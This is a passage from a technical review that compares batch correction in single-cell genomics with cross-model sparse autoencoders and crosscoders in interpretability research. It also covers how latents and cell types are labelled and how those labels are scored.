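where O is the number of cells from the same batch in the cluster, E is the number expected if the batches were evenly mixed, and θ sets how strongly Harmony favours mixing. Suppose that two batches are equally large and that a cluster of 100 cells has 90 from batch 1. With θ = 2, the factor is (50/90)² = 0.31 for cells from batch 1 and (50/10)² = 25 for cells from batch 2. In the second step, Harmony moves each batch's cells towards the cluster's overall centre. It repeats both steps until the clusters settle.

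In the example above, a cluster of only T cells would come entirely from batch 1, so Harmony's objective favors adding the natural killer cells to it. If Harmony did add them, and the two types were equally numerous, both would move to about (1.5, 1.5).

Lopez and colleagues took a different approach in 2018 with scVI, a neural network that compresses each cell's counts, x, into a short list of numbers, z, and then predicts the counts from it. The part that makes the prediction also receives the batch label, s. Training minimises

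Loss = −E[log p(x | z, s)] + KL(q(z | x, s) ‖ p(z))

The first term is small when the network assigns a high probability to the counts the laboratory observed. The second measures how far the distribution of z for each cell, q, departs from a standard bell curve, p, so storing information in z increases this term. The network receives the batch label separately, without increasing the second term, which discourages it from storing the batch in z as well. Biologists then use z to cluster the cells.

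scVI could also merge the two types in the example. A z that means only "not a B cell" is enough if the label reveals the batch, because every such cell in batch 1 is a T cell and every one in batch 2 is a natural killer cell. All three methods are at risk when a real difference coincides with a difference between batches.

### What the benchmarks reward

Luecken, Büttner and colleagues compared 16 correction methods in *Benchmarking atlas-level data integration in single-cell genomics* (2022). Counting different ways of preparing the data, they tested 68 combinations on 13 tasks, with more than 1.2 million cells in total. The tasks included human pancreas, lung and immune cells, as well as simulated data. They used 14 measures, some of how well the batches mixed and others of how well the biology survived, and combined them as

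Score = 0.4 × batch removal + 0.6 × biological conservation

Neither part of the score is useful alone. A method that moved every cell to the same point would mix the batches perfectly but erase all the biological differences, while a method that did nothing would preserve both those differences and the batch effects. With these weights, a method scoring 0.5 on batch removal and 0.8 on conservation gets the same total, 0.68, as one scoring 0.8 and 0.6. The first is better for a researcher looking for rare cell types because it preserves more of the biology.

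Among the methods for removing batch effects, Scanorama, scGen, scVI and scANVI (a relative of scVI that also uses cell-type labels) did particularly well on complex tasks, while Harmony did well on simpler ones. Scaling every gene to the same variance before correction tended to make the methods remove more of the batch effects but preserve less of the biological variation.

Antonsson and Melsted (2025) instead tested how batch correction affects data that don't need it. They randomly divided cells from a single experiment into two invented batches and ran eight methods on them. A well-calibrated method should leave such data almost unchanged. Mutual nearest neighbours, scVI and LIGER often altered the data considerably, and four others left detectable artefacts. Only Harmony did consistently well, and it was the only method they recommended.

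That recommendation seems to conflict with the 2022 ranking because the two studies measured different risks. The 2022 study tested how well methods correct large batch effects, and the other tested how much they distort data that has no batch effects. An atlas maker with many mismatched datasets may reasonably accept some distortion from scVI, but someone combining two runs from the same laboratory has less reason to.

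Other critics object to the scores themselves. Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025) examined the silhouette, which for each cell is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

When researchers use the silhouette score to judge mixing, they compare a cell's average distance to others from its own batch (a) with its average distance to cells from the nearest other batch (b). A score of 0, which occurs when a equals b, counts as perfect mixing. But the score can be 0 even when half the data have not merged with the other half. Suppose batches 1 and 2 overlap completely, and so do batches 3 and 4, while the two pairs remain far apart. Every cell still has a nearby batch for which b equals a, so its score is 0.

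Wang, Leskovec and Regev (2025) showed that measures of biological conservation can mislead too. They trained a simple network called Islander to pull cells with the same label together. It beat established methods on the standard scores, but it separated the cell types into islands and distorted the relationships between them, including developmental ones. The scores rewarded agreement with the same labels Islander was trained on. Wang and colleagues proposed checking whether the distances between cell types after correction resemble those within individual batches before correction. The same problem could arise when researchers train a shared dictionary of concepts and then evaluate it by measuring the agreement that the training rewarded.

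### Two dictionaries for one model

Interpretability researchers face several counterparts of the batch effect. Training an SAE with a different random seed or on different text can change its latents, even when the model stays the same. Different layers of the same model contain partly different information. Models from different families have different tokenizers (the software that divides text into tokens) and may differ in size and training data.

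The random seed is the simplest case because every difference it causes is technical. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They then matched the latents one to one to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

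By this standard, SAEs with about 32,000 latents trained on Pythia 160M, a small open model, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. The share of an SAE's latents found in no other SAE fell slowly as more SAEs were trained, and was still about 35% with nine seeds for Pythia. Many of these unmatched latents had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a catalogue based on one training run would miss interpretable latents that another run would find.

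Leask and colleagues had found much higher overlap, 94%, in GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier studies with high overlap used smaller dictionaries and the older design that penalises the total strength of the latents. In their own tests, that design gave more overlap than TopK. Larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. The conclusion that SAEs are unstable is therefore too general, but the designs that reconstruct activations best seem to be among the least stable.

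In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and scored each latent's stability as the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained a close match. The average score was about 75%, but most latents recurred in nearly every SAE or in almost none. The unstable latents were active less often and tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Removing them harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable latents did, even when the team removed four times as many unstable ones to make up for how rarely they were active.

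The unstable latents had some structure. Their directions occupied a smaller part of the activation space than those of the stable latents, and roughly the same part in each SAE. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE worked almost as well on another.

Two SAEs can cover the same space even if none of their individual latents match. Suppose one SAE has latents along the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has latents along (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. The latents within each set are at right angles to one another, and both sets cover the same three dimensions. But the highest cosine similarity between a latent in one set and a latent in the other is 0.67, so with a threshold of 0.7, the two SAEs would have no matching latents.

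Gerasimov and colleagues also tried something like the consensus procedure that biologists use for gene programs. They pooled latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and used the most stable ones to initialize a new SAE of the usual size. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much of the variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. This is good evidence that a catalogue can remove much of the random seed's influence with little loss of explained variance, though the further training made some latents less stable again.

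### Shared concepts that look specific to one model

Comparing dictionaries from two different models adds the models' differences to those caused by the seed. Crosscoders, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced, avoid matching separate dictionaries by training one for both models. Each latent has a single strength, f, for a given piece of text, but a separate direction in each model, a in model A and b in model B. In its original form, the crosscoder minimises

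Loss = ‖x_A − Σ f a‖² + ‖x_B − Σ f b‖² + λ Σ f (‖a‖ + ‖b‖)

where x_A and x_B are the two models' activations and the sums run over the latents (leaving out constant offsets). The last term is the sparsity penalty. Researchers then compare the lengths of a and b. If b has a length of nearly zero, the latent contributes nothing to rebuilding model B, so it appears to belong to model A alone.

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that this conclusion is often wrong. They compared the base version of Gemma 2 2B, trained only to predict text, with the version Google trained further as a chatbot. They found two ways the penalty can make a concept that exists in both models look specific to the chat model.

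The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose that a concept has strength 3 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and that λ is 1. If the latent contributes u to the first reconstruction and v to the second, the loss is

(3 − u)² + (0.4 − v)² + u + v

The best value of u is 2.5. The best value of v is 0, because any other value would add more to the penalty than it removes from the error. The crosscoder then has no direction for this concept in the base model, even though the concept is there, and the missing 0.4 becomes part of the base model's reconstruction error.

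The second is latent decoupling. If a concept is equally strong in both models, the crosscoder can represent it with one latent that has a direction of length 1 in each model, or with two latents that are active together, one for each model. The penalty is 2f either way, so training does not favor the shared latent. In the second case, a researcher would see a chat-only latent and a base-only latent instead of one shared concept. Minder and colleagues found pairs of this kind whose directions were identical.

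To detect both problems, the researchers took each latent that looked chat-only, calculated what multiple of it best fitted each model's activations, and compared the base model's multiple with the chat model's. They did this separately for the crosscoder's errors, which reveal shrinkage, and for its reconstructions, which reveal decoupling. Most of the 3,176 apparently chat-only latents failed at least one test.

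They addressed this with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of texts and doesn't penalize the length of the directions. Shrinking a direction therefore no longer reduces a penalty, and using two latents for one concept takes up two of a limited number of places. Most of the chat-only latents in this crosscoder passed both tests. They included latents for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and several kinds of request that the model refuses.

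Minder and colleagues also tested whether these latents affected behaviour. They added the chat-specific latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured the gap between the resulting predictions and those of the unmodified chat model. Among the candidates from the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half with the most one-sided directions closed 50% of the gap over the first few tokens of a reply, while the other half closed 6%. In the original crosscoder, the same ranking did not identify the more important latents. Even with the better crosscoder, researchers cannot tell whether the chat model has learned a new concept or uses an old one in new situations.

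### One dictionary for four models

A catalogue covering many models needs a method that works on more than two. In 2025, Thasarathan and colleagues introduced universal SAEs for vision models. At each training step, one randomly chosen model's encoder selects the latents, and every model's decoder is trained to reconstruct that model's activation from them. SPARC, which Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues published in 2026, adds up the scores from all the models and selects one shared set of latents. SPARC works less well when only one model's scores are available.

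Ognev and colleagues trained SharedSAE, a shared dictionary for language models that combines these ideas. They first had to match pieces of text across the models, because one tokenizer may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". Extending a method from Jiralerspong and Bricken's *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), they lengthened the shortest piece until every model's piece contained the same text. They then took each model's activation at the last token of its piece. In 93% of cases, a single token from each model already matched.

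This matching gives interpretability researchers an advantage over biologists. Biologists cannot sequence the same cell in two batches, so they have to guess which cells correspond, and that guess was wrong in the natural killer cell example. Interpretability researchers can give every model exactly the same sentence, so they always know which activations correspond, though not which latents do.

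Each model's encoder next scores all 32,768 latents. If aₘ is the list of scores from model m, SharedSAE selects

I = TopK(Σ aₘ / ‖aₘ‖)

which is the set of 128 latents with the highest combined scores. Dividing by the length of each list gives the models equal votes. Without this step, Gemma 3, whose activations are much larger, had 93% of the vote. In half of the training steps, one model chosen at random makes the selection alone, so that the dictionary also works when only one model is running.

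The loss has two main parts. The first measures how well each model's decoder rebuilds that model's activation from its own latent strengths, and the second measures how well it does so from the other models' latent strengths, after rescaling. The second part pushes each latent to represent the same thing in every model. Latent 8,319, for example, responded to the word "free" in all four.

Ognev and colleagues then selected latents separately for each model and measured how well each latent's strength in one model correlated with its strength in the other on the same text. For separate SAEs, they paired each latent with its best match in the other model's SAE.

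| Method | Variance explained | Median correlation between models |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | 83.1% | 0.43 |
| SharedSAE | 80.3% | 0.79 |
| Universal SAE | 76.0% | 0.00 |
| SPARC | 61.3% | 0.00 |

SharedSAE therefore kept 96.6% of the explained variance of separate SAEs, and its correlations were 1.8 times as high. On a typical token, all four models shared 59 of 128 latents. SPARC's median correlations of zero exaggerate its failure, because they include thousands of rare latents that the three models other than Gemma used but that were inconsistent across them. When latents were selected for each model separately, Gemma used only about a quarter of SPARC's dictionary, and its correlations with the other models were 0.74 to 0.77 on the latents they shared.

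Ognev and colleagues also matched two SAEs trained on Qwen3 from different seeds and found a median correlation of 0.77. SharedSAE's latents thus agreed across four different models about as well as separate SAEs agreed within one. A likely reason is that when several sets of latents would work equally well, separate SAEs each end up with their own set, while joint training makes all the models use the same one.

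Ognev and colleagues can add a new model without changing the existing latents or their labels. They train a separate encoder and decoder for it on text for which the original models have already selected the latents. They repeated the procedure four times, each time leaving out one of the original models and adding it afterwards. On average, the added model kept 98% of the explained variance of its own separate SAE. Qwen3.5-2B, which has a substantially different architecture, kept 97%. Hunyuan-1.8B, whose developer made none of the original four models, and a chatbot version of Llama 3.2 1B both did about as well as with their own SAEs.

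### How much of the agreement is built in

Some of this agreement results directly from the training. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that the training optimises two of their three criteria for agreement (the choice of latents and their strengths), but not the third, shared meaning.

They measured part of the effect by training without the loss for rebuilding one model from another. In an earlier version of the experiment, this reduced the median correlation from 0.87 to 0.70 and halved the overlap between the texts that activated a latent most strongly in each model. The share of variance in one model that another model's latents could explain fell from 60% to 4%. This run still used joint selection, so it does not show how much the models would agree without any pressure to do so.

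Other tests make it unlikely that the agreement is only an artefact. On Wikipedia articles, which were not in the SharedSAE's training data, the median correlation was still 0.72. For each of 90 latents, the team also wrote four separate descriptions, one from each model's strongest examples, before comparing them. All four descriptions gave the same concept for 88 of the latents. But the team had picked most of the candidates partly for their high correlation between models, so the proportion of matching latents in the whole dictionary is probably lower.

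The evidence that a latent does the same thing in each model is weaker. When Ognev and colleagues strengthened the same latent in two models and listed the 30 tokens it made most likely in each, the median overlap was 19%, compared with 0% for mismatched latents. The 19% figure is too low because it counts only identical strings, and a latent for geological layers promoted English words in Gemma but their Chinese equivalents in Qwen. Strengthening the latents for geological layers and for text in capital letters changed the writing of all four models as expected. Strengthening those for religious discourse, war reporting and nutrition worked in three models, and strengthening latents that detect single words, such as month names, worked in none.

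Successfully adding a new model is not independent evidence either, because training pushes it towards latents that the other models have already selected. A useful control would be a model with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. Its activations still contain some information about which token it received, so it might correlate well with the others on latents for single words. If it also correlated well on latents for abstract topics, the procedure would be creating the agreement.

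Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, object that methods such as universal SAEs and SPARC align only the numbering of the latents. Each model still has its own direction for latent 8,319, so nothing in the dictionary is common except the number and the label. Their method first uses fixed random projections to give all the models' activations the same length. A single encoder then computes the latents for every model, and a learned gate, a number between 0 and 1 for each latent, divides it between a shared dictionary and private dictionaries for the individual models. The reconstruction for model i is

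x̂ᵢ = z_shared D + z_private Dᵢ

The shared part, D, is the same for all models, and the private part, Dᵢ, belongs to model i. In tests on three vision models, the shared part alone explained 54% of the variance, and both parts together explained 60%. One term in the loss rewards the shared part for rebuilding everything by itself, and another rewards the models for activating the same latents. So although 54% is nine-tenths of 60%, this doesn't mean that the models have nine-tenths of their concepts in common. Separating shared from private parts would suit a concept catalogue well, but the method explains much less of the variance than SharedSAE does, and Zhu and Luo tested it only on vision models.

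### What makes two components the same

High correlation is only one possible reason to give parts of two models the same name. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, takes inspiration from the way neuroscientists compare cell types across animals, and lists five criteria. Two components may

- perform the same function;
- be in similar positions, such as the middle layers;
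- appear at the same stage of training;
- have similar connections to other components;
- correspond to similar regions or structures among the model's weights or activations.

Trott tested the second and third on attention heads, which let a model bring information from one token to another. He followed heads that attend mainly to the previous token through the training of four sizes of Pythia model, with nine random seeds for each size. In all four sizes, these heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. Their development was strikingly similar across seeds, but their positions in the model varied much more. A catalogue that identified these heads by layer and number would therefore miss many counterparts across seeds that could be found by comparing how the heads developed.

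The test covers a very simple component, and Trott measured what the heads attended to but did not intervene to find out what they did. The criteria are still useful because they clarify what researchers claim when they give components the same label. SharedSAE's latents match well in the texts that activate them and less well in their effects. A shared catalogue could record these two kinds of match separately, so that a user who wants to change a model's behaviour does not rely on a match tested only on what activates the latent.

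### When the difference is what matters

Biologists usually want to remove batch effects. They may want to keep a difference between healthy and diseased lungs, but hardly anyone wants to know how one laboratory's enzymes affected its cells. But someone auditing a new AI model often wants to find whatever it has that an older, more familiar model lacks, especially if nobody thought to test for it. A method that makes the two models look alike could remove those differences.

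In SharedSAE, 1,397 latents seemed specific to one model in a sample of 20,000 tokens, but only 305 of them still did in a sample of 100,000. After further checks, Ognev and colleagues found just 24 latents in the whole dictionary that clearly responded in one model only, 21 of them in Gemma. This is only weak evidence that the four models are similar. A latent that only one model uses cannot help to rebuild the others, so training would discourage such latents even if the models differed in important ways.

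Ordinary crosscoders have a similar bias, because a latent that helps rebuild both models reduces the loss more than one that helps with only one. The sparsity penalty can have the opposite effect, so a crosscoder may miss real differences and also show false ones. The latents specific to one model are often hard to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that these latents tend to be active on a lot of text and respond to several unrelated things.

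Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved part of the dictionary for each model. In their dedicated feature crosscoder, latents in model A's part cannot help reconstruct model B's activations, and vice versa, so training does not push them to become shared. In artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them specific to one model, this design recovered more of the specific concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it usually produced more false positives. An auditor may accept these, since further tests can rule them out but cannot recover a difference the method missed. False positives are more harmful in a shared atlas because they become permanent entries.

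Researchers comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B found a latent specific to Qwen for alignment with the views of the Chinese Communist Party. Weakening it led Qwen to answer a question about Tiananmen Square more truthfully. A latent specific to Llama made that model assert American superiority. In a second comparison, the researchers found a latent in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. They had not known to look for it. "Specific" here refers to the representation. Llama presumably also encodes information about the Party's views, but has no matching direction that controls its answers in the same way.

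These successes were exceptions, since most latents in the reserved parts did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The random seed also affected which latents appeared. The broad latent for the Party's views appeared in every run, but the latent for American superiority and several narrower ones did not.

An auditor could estimate the number of false differences by adapting Antonsson and Melsted's test, which split one experiment into two invented batches. The auditor could train a crosscoder on two copies of one model, after rotating the second copy's activations so that the numbers no longer match. Since the copies have learned the same things, every latent that appears specific to one of them is an artefact. A dedicated feature crosscoder would be especially worth testing this way, because it reserves latents for each model whether or not the models differ. If 100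 latents passed the auditor's filters for the two copies and 400 passed for two different models, about a quarter of the 400 would probably be artefacts.

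## How entries get their names and how the names are tested

An auditor who finds a latent in only one model still has to work out what it represents, and most users of a catalogue see only an entry's name. In both cell biology and interpretability, language models now write many of the names, often without a person checking each one.

### From marker genes to a cell type

A good marker gene is active in most cells of a cluster and in few cells outside it. To find such genes, software often uses the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks every cell by one gene's activity and checks whether the cluster's cells rank higher than chance would explain. The test depends on this probability:

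A = P(a random cell in the cluster is more active than a random cell outside it)

Ties count as half. A gene unrelated to the cluster has an A of 0.5, and a perfect marker has an A of 1. The quantity A is the AUROC, which Smith and colleagues used for detectors of harmful prompts.

Suppose a bone sample contains 1,000 cells and one cluster has 100 of them. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table treats each gene as either active or inactive in a cell.

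| Gene | Active inside | Active outside | A | Share of active cells that are inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *COL1A1* | 95 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 0.88 | 35% |
| *BGLAP* | 60 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 0.80 | 87% |
| *COL2A1* | 1 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 0.46 | 1% |

*COL1A1* helps make type I collagen, which both fibroblasts and osteoblasts (the cells that build bone) produce. *COL2A1* makes type II collagen, which is typical of chondrocytes, the cells of cartilage. The first and third rows therefore rule out chondrocytes but leave fibroblasts and osteoblasts. *BGLAP* makes a protein typical of bone, so the analyst can name the cluster "osteoblasts". *BGLAP* has a lower A than *COL1A1* because many osteoblasts show no trace of it, but the analyst bases the name on it because it is the more specific marker.

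Without *BGLAP*, the shared collagen marker would support no name more precise than "stromal cells". In *Assessing GPT-4 for cell type annotation in single-cell RNA-seq analysis*, Hou and Ji (2024) describe a similar case, in which GPT-4 named some clusters fibroblasts or osteoblasts where the original researchers had written only "stromal cells". Type I collagen genes were much more active in these clusters than type II genes, so Hou and Ji conclude that GPT-4's names were more accurate. This evidence rules out chondrocytes, but it can't show whether GPT-4 chose correctly between fibroblasts and osteoblasts.

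Stress causes a different mistake. The enzymes and warmth that laboratories use to separate cells can switch on genes such as *FOS*, *JUN* and the heat-shock genes in many types of cell. If some osteoblasts spent longer in the enzyme, these genes could fill the top of their marker list, and an analyst might report the stressed cells as a new subtype.

In a damaged sample, burst cells release RNA that drifts into other cells' droplets. If many osteoblasts burst, *BGLAP* might appear in 180 of the 900 outside cells instead of 9. Only 25% of the cells with active *BGLAP* would then belong to the cluster, so *BGLAP*, the best marker in the table, would look worse than *COL1A1*. Other clusters would seem to contain cells that make bone protein.

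### Experts, classifiers and language models

Hou and Ji tested whether GPT-4 could name cell clusters as experts do from a short prompt listing the tissue and each cluster's marker genes. They used ten datasets from five species and scored each name 1 if it fully matched the original researchers' name, 0.5 if only the broad type matched, and 0 otherwise. GPT-4 did best when given the top ten genes from a Wilcoxon test.

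In most studies and tissues, GPT-4's names fully or partly matched the researchers' for over 75% of the cell types. That figure can include vague names, because partial matches count. If six names out of ten match fully, two match partly and two are wrong, the match rate is 80%, the average score is 0.7 (with a partial match scored as 0.5), and only 60% of the names are the same.

GPT-4's labels matched the researchers' more often for major types, such as T cells, than for subtypes. It did poorly on B-cell lymphoma and slightly worse on groups of ten cells or fewer. When given the same genes again, it repeated its most common answer 85% of the time. It did best when the marker genes came from the literature, with full matches for at least 70% of types in most tissues. GPT-4 had presumably been trained on much of the same literature. Some of the datasets were older than its training cutoff,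 so the published answers may have been in its training data.

Hou and Ji also tested whether GPT-4 could tell known cell types from unknown ones. It was right 99% of the time, but each "unknown" type was a list of ten random human genes. A real undiscovered type would probably share many genes with a related known type, which would make it much easier to misname.

Automatic classifiers take their names from cells that somebody has already labelled, or from databases of markers. GPT-4 had higher average agreement than SingleR, which uses a labelled reference, and ScType, which uses a marker database. A newer classifier, scTab, learned from over 22 million cells. *Artificial Intelligence Revolution in Transcriptomics* gives its macro F1 score as 0.44 to 0.82 across 15 organs. For one cell type, the F1 score is

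F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of cells given that name that really have it, and R is the share of the type's cells that the classifier finds. The macro score is the plain average over all types, so a rare type counts as much as a common one. Classifiers of this sort can't recognise a type that is absent from their reference data, although some other methods try to flag cells that resemble nothing in the reference.

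Language models have also recently been used to name cell types and gene sets. *Advancing automated cell type annotation with large language models* cites a test of commercial models, run with the software AnnDictionary on cells from many human organs. *A Community Standard Multispecies Cell Atlas of the Basal Ganglia* describes BRAINCELL-AID, a group of AI agents that search the literature before naming a set of brain marker genes.

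| Method | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023 version) | Ten datasets | Full or partial match for over 75% of types in most tissues |
| Commercial language models | Human organs | Above 80–90% accuracy for most major types |
| BRAINCELL-AID | Mouse and human brain | 77% and 74% accuracy |
| scTab | 15 organs | Macro F1 of 0.44 to 0.82 |

These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the tasks differ in difficulty and in what counts as correct. Comparisons with published names also assume the published names are correct. The specialists who named the cells in the lung atlas changed many of the original labels, so a method that matched the original labels perfectly would have repeated many doubtful ones.

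Combining methods can catch some errors. *CellTypeAgent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose names, then checks them against databases. It reports higher accuracy than existing methods on 303 cell types. *Study on tumor ecology and precision medicine strategy*, which describes an atlas of mouth cancer, used four kinds of evidence for each cluster: ranked marker genes, two labelled reference sets, a marker database, and 23,924 cells that already had names. Agreement among such methods is less reassuring than it looks, because the databases, reference sets and language models all depend on overlapping published work and could all repeat the same old mistake about a marker.

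### Writing a label for a latent

The usual procedure for latents uses three language models, which *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren et al., 2025) calls the subject, the explainer and the evaluator. One model can fill two of these roles. The subject is the model under study. The explainer reads the passages that activate a latent most strongly and writes a label, and the evaluator tests the label. One common prompt gives the explainer five passages, with a number beside each token showing how strongly it activates the latent. Another gives it 20 passages with the active tokens marked.

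Labels written this way are often vague or long-winded. Boggust and colleagues cite a latent that responded to "54" but was labelled as a sequence indicating a year, a time or a numeric reference often associated with events. They replaced free English with a small formal language, in which a label can specify an exact string, all forms of a word, or a category of meaning, and can restrict any of these to a context. The typical label was 41 characters long, compared with 139 and 55 for two ordinary methods, and was about as accurate. Similar latents were also more likely to get the same label, which makes duplicates easier to find in a catalogue.

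Bills and colleagues introduced the best-known test, simulation, in 2023. An evaluator uses only the label to predict how strongly each token of a new text will activate the latent. For example, if the label is "bridges" and the text is "the old bridge fell", the evaluator would probably predict a high activation on "bridge" and low activations on the other words. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

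| | the | old | bridge | fell | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | – |
| Predicted from "bridges" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Predicted from "old structures" | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.46 |

Scores depend heavily on which texts the evaluator receives. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores were significantly lower on random fragments alone than when those were mixed with the fragments that activated the latent most. A label based on the top passages describes a latent's strongest responses but may not describe its weaker ones well. The SAE latents still scored higher than the alternatives on random text, so the method's advantage did not depend on choosing favourable passages.

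Predicting a latent's activation on every token takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use detection, which Tigges and colleagues also applied to neurons, or a stricter test called fuzzing. In fuzzing, the evaluator sees passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether those tokens activate the latent. A label that gives only the general subject of a passage can pass detection but will usually fail fuzzing.

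### Four scores for one label

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, argue that a single score can hide a bad label, and measure four properties instead.

Clarity shows whether somebody could use the label to activate the latent. The evaluator writes new texts from the label, and the researchers compare them with random texts:

Clarity = |2A − 1|

Here A is the probability from the marker-gene test, computed for texts instead of cells. If a text written from the label activates the latent more than a random text does in 90% of pairs, clarity is 0.8. The formula ignores the sign because a neuron can represent a concept by becoming less active.

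To measure responsiveness, the evaluator reads existing texts, some of which strongly activate the latent, and judges whether the concept is absent, partly present or clearly present in each. The researchers discard the texts rated partly present and apply the same formula to the rest.

Purity is calculated from the same judgments but drops more when unrelated texts activate the latent strongly. The researchers sort the texts from strongest to weakest activation. At each text that contains the concept, they calculate the share of texts up to that point that contain it, and purity is the average of those shares. Suppose 2 texts out of 102 contain the concept, and they rank third and fourth. They rank above 98 of the 100 other texts, so A is 0.98 and responsiveness is 0.96. But purity is only (1/3 + 2/4)/2 = 0.42, because the two strongest texts are about something else. *COL1A1* had the same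 weakness as a marker, because its A was high but it was also active in many cells outside the cluster.

Faithfulness measures whether the latent affects what the model writes:

Faithfulness = (R − R₀) / (1 − R₀)

R₀ is the share of the model's texts that express the concept when the latent is set to zero, and R is the highest share at any of the strengths the researchers try. If the share rises from 10% to 28%, faithfulness is 0.2. If no strength raises the share, faithfulness is 0.

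A latent for the expression "under someone's belt", labelled only "belt", shows why one score isn't enough. The label scored high on responsiveness and purity because the passages that activated the latent contained the word. Clarity was low, since a language model asked to write about belts rarely produced the expression.

Puri and colleagues applied the scores to about 1,000 randomly chosen units at a time from one layer of Gemma 2 2B. The table shows the average scores for labels written by their own version of the usual method.

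| Units | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Latents, smaller SAE (16,000) | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Latents, larger SAE (65,000) | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

Latents were purer than neurons but harder to describe precisely, and the larger dictionary scored lower on every measure. Puri and colleagues suspect that its latents represent finer distinctions, which the explainer fails to describe. If so, a more detailed catalogue will tend to have worse names unless its makers also improve the labelling. Clarity rose from 0.39 with the weakest explainer to 0.61 with GPT-4o, and from 0.56 with five example passages to 0.60 with fifty.

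Neurons may have scored lower than latents on faithfulness partly because Puri and colleagues changed them by less. They multiplied each neuron's existing activation, so a neuron near zero stayed near zero, whereas for latents they started from the highest activation seen in ordinary text. Shone and Dunlap's success in steering models with neurons also suggests that the score understates what neurons can do.

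The four scores also capture qualities that simulation misses. In a Llama model, the 10% of neurons with the best simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than a random selection, and worse purity.

### Convincing labels that turn out to be wrong

A label can fit every passage the explainer saw and fail on the next dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that each dataset suggested a clear but different label for neuron 221 in BERT, an early language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated the neuron asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they gave the dates of historical events, and in novels, they described characters taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase.

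Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both found one in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, 82% of the sets that most activated a random direction, and 14% of randomly chosen sets. They rarely agreed on a pattern in the randomly chosen sets, so they were not imagining the patterns in the others. But random directions, which nobody would expect to represent anything in particular, looked just as meaningful as neurons. Each neuron also had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets.

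This is partly due to how BERT arranges sentences. Each dataset occupies its own region of the activation space, and neighbouring sentences within a region tend to be similar, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours and to have something in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every label on several datasets. Biologists have a similar reason to test markers in several tissues, since *COL1A1*, for example, picks out fibroblasts well in a tissue without osteoblasts but poorly in bone.

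A second problem is that labels can score well even when the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models of various sizes and on copies with random weights. In many settings, labels for the random models' latents scored about as well in fuzzing as those for the trained models'. Scores fell to nearly chance only in a control that gave a token new random numbers each time it occurred. Among the smallest models, the trained versions did score clearly higher, which agrees with an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues on a one-layer model.

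The high scores can reflect correct labels. Even a random network's activations depend on the input word, so an SAE can find a latent for "bridge". The label "the word 'bridge'" is then correct, although the model has learned nothing. To detect this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy formula that Sikkema and colleagues applied to cell labels. A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 2.08. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as expected if latents become more abstract, but stayed low in the random models. A catalogue could record each latent's entropy beside its label score.

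The third problem is that most labels describe what activates a latent, not what it does. Puri and colleagues compared their usual labels with labels based only on the tokens that a latent makes more likely. The token-based labels had higher faithfulness (0.29 against 0.21) but lower clarity (0.38 against 0.57). Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in 2025 that labels based on both kinds of evidence were more accurate.

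Causal tests can distinguish between labels that fit the same passages. For example, strengthening the question-mark latent from the harmful-intent study would help show whether it affects how the model treats harmless requests or only how the model punctuates.

These tests have gaps too. FADE's faithfulness score takes the best result from several steering strengths, does not check whether the resulting text still makes sense, and largely misses latents that suppress a concept.

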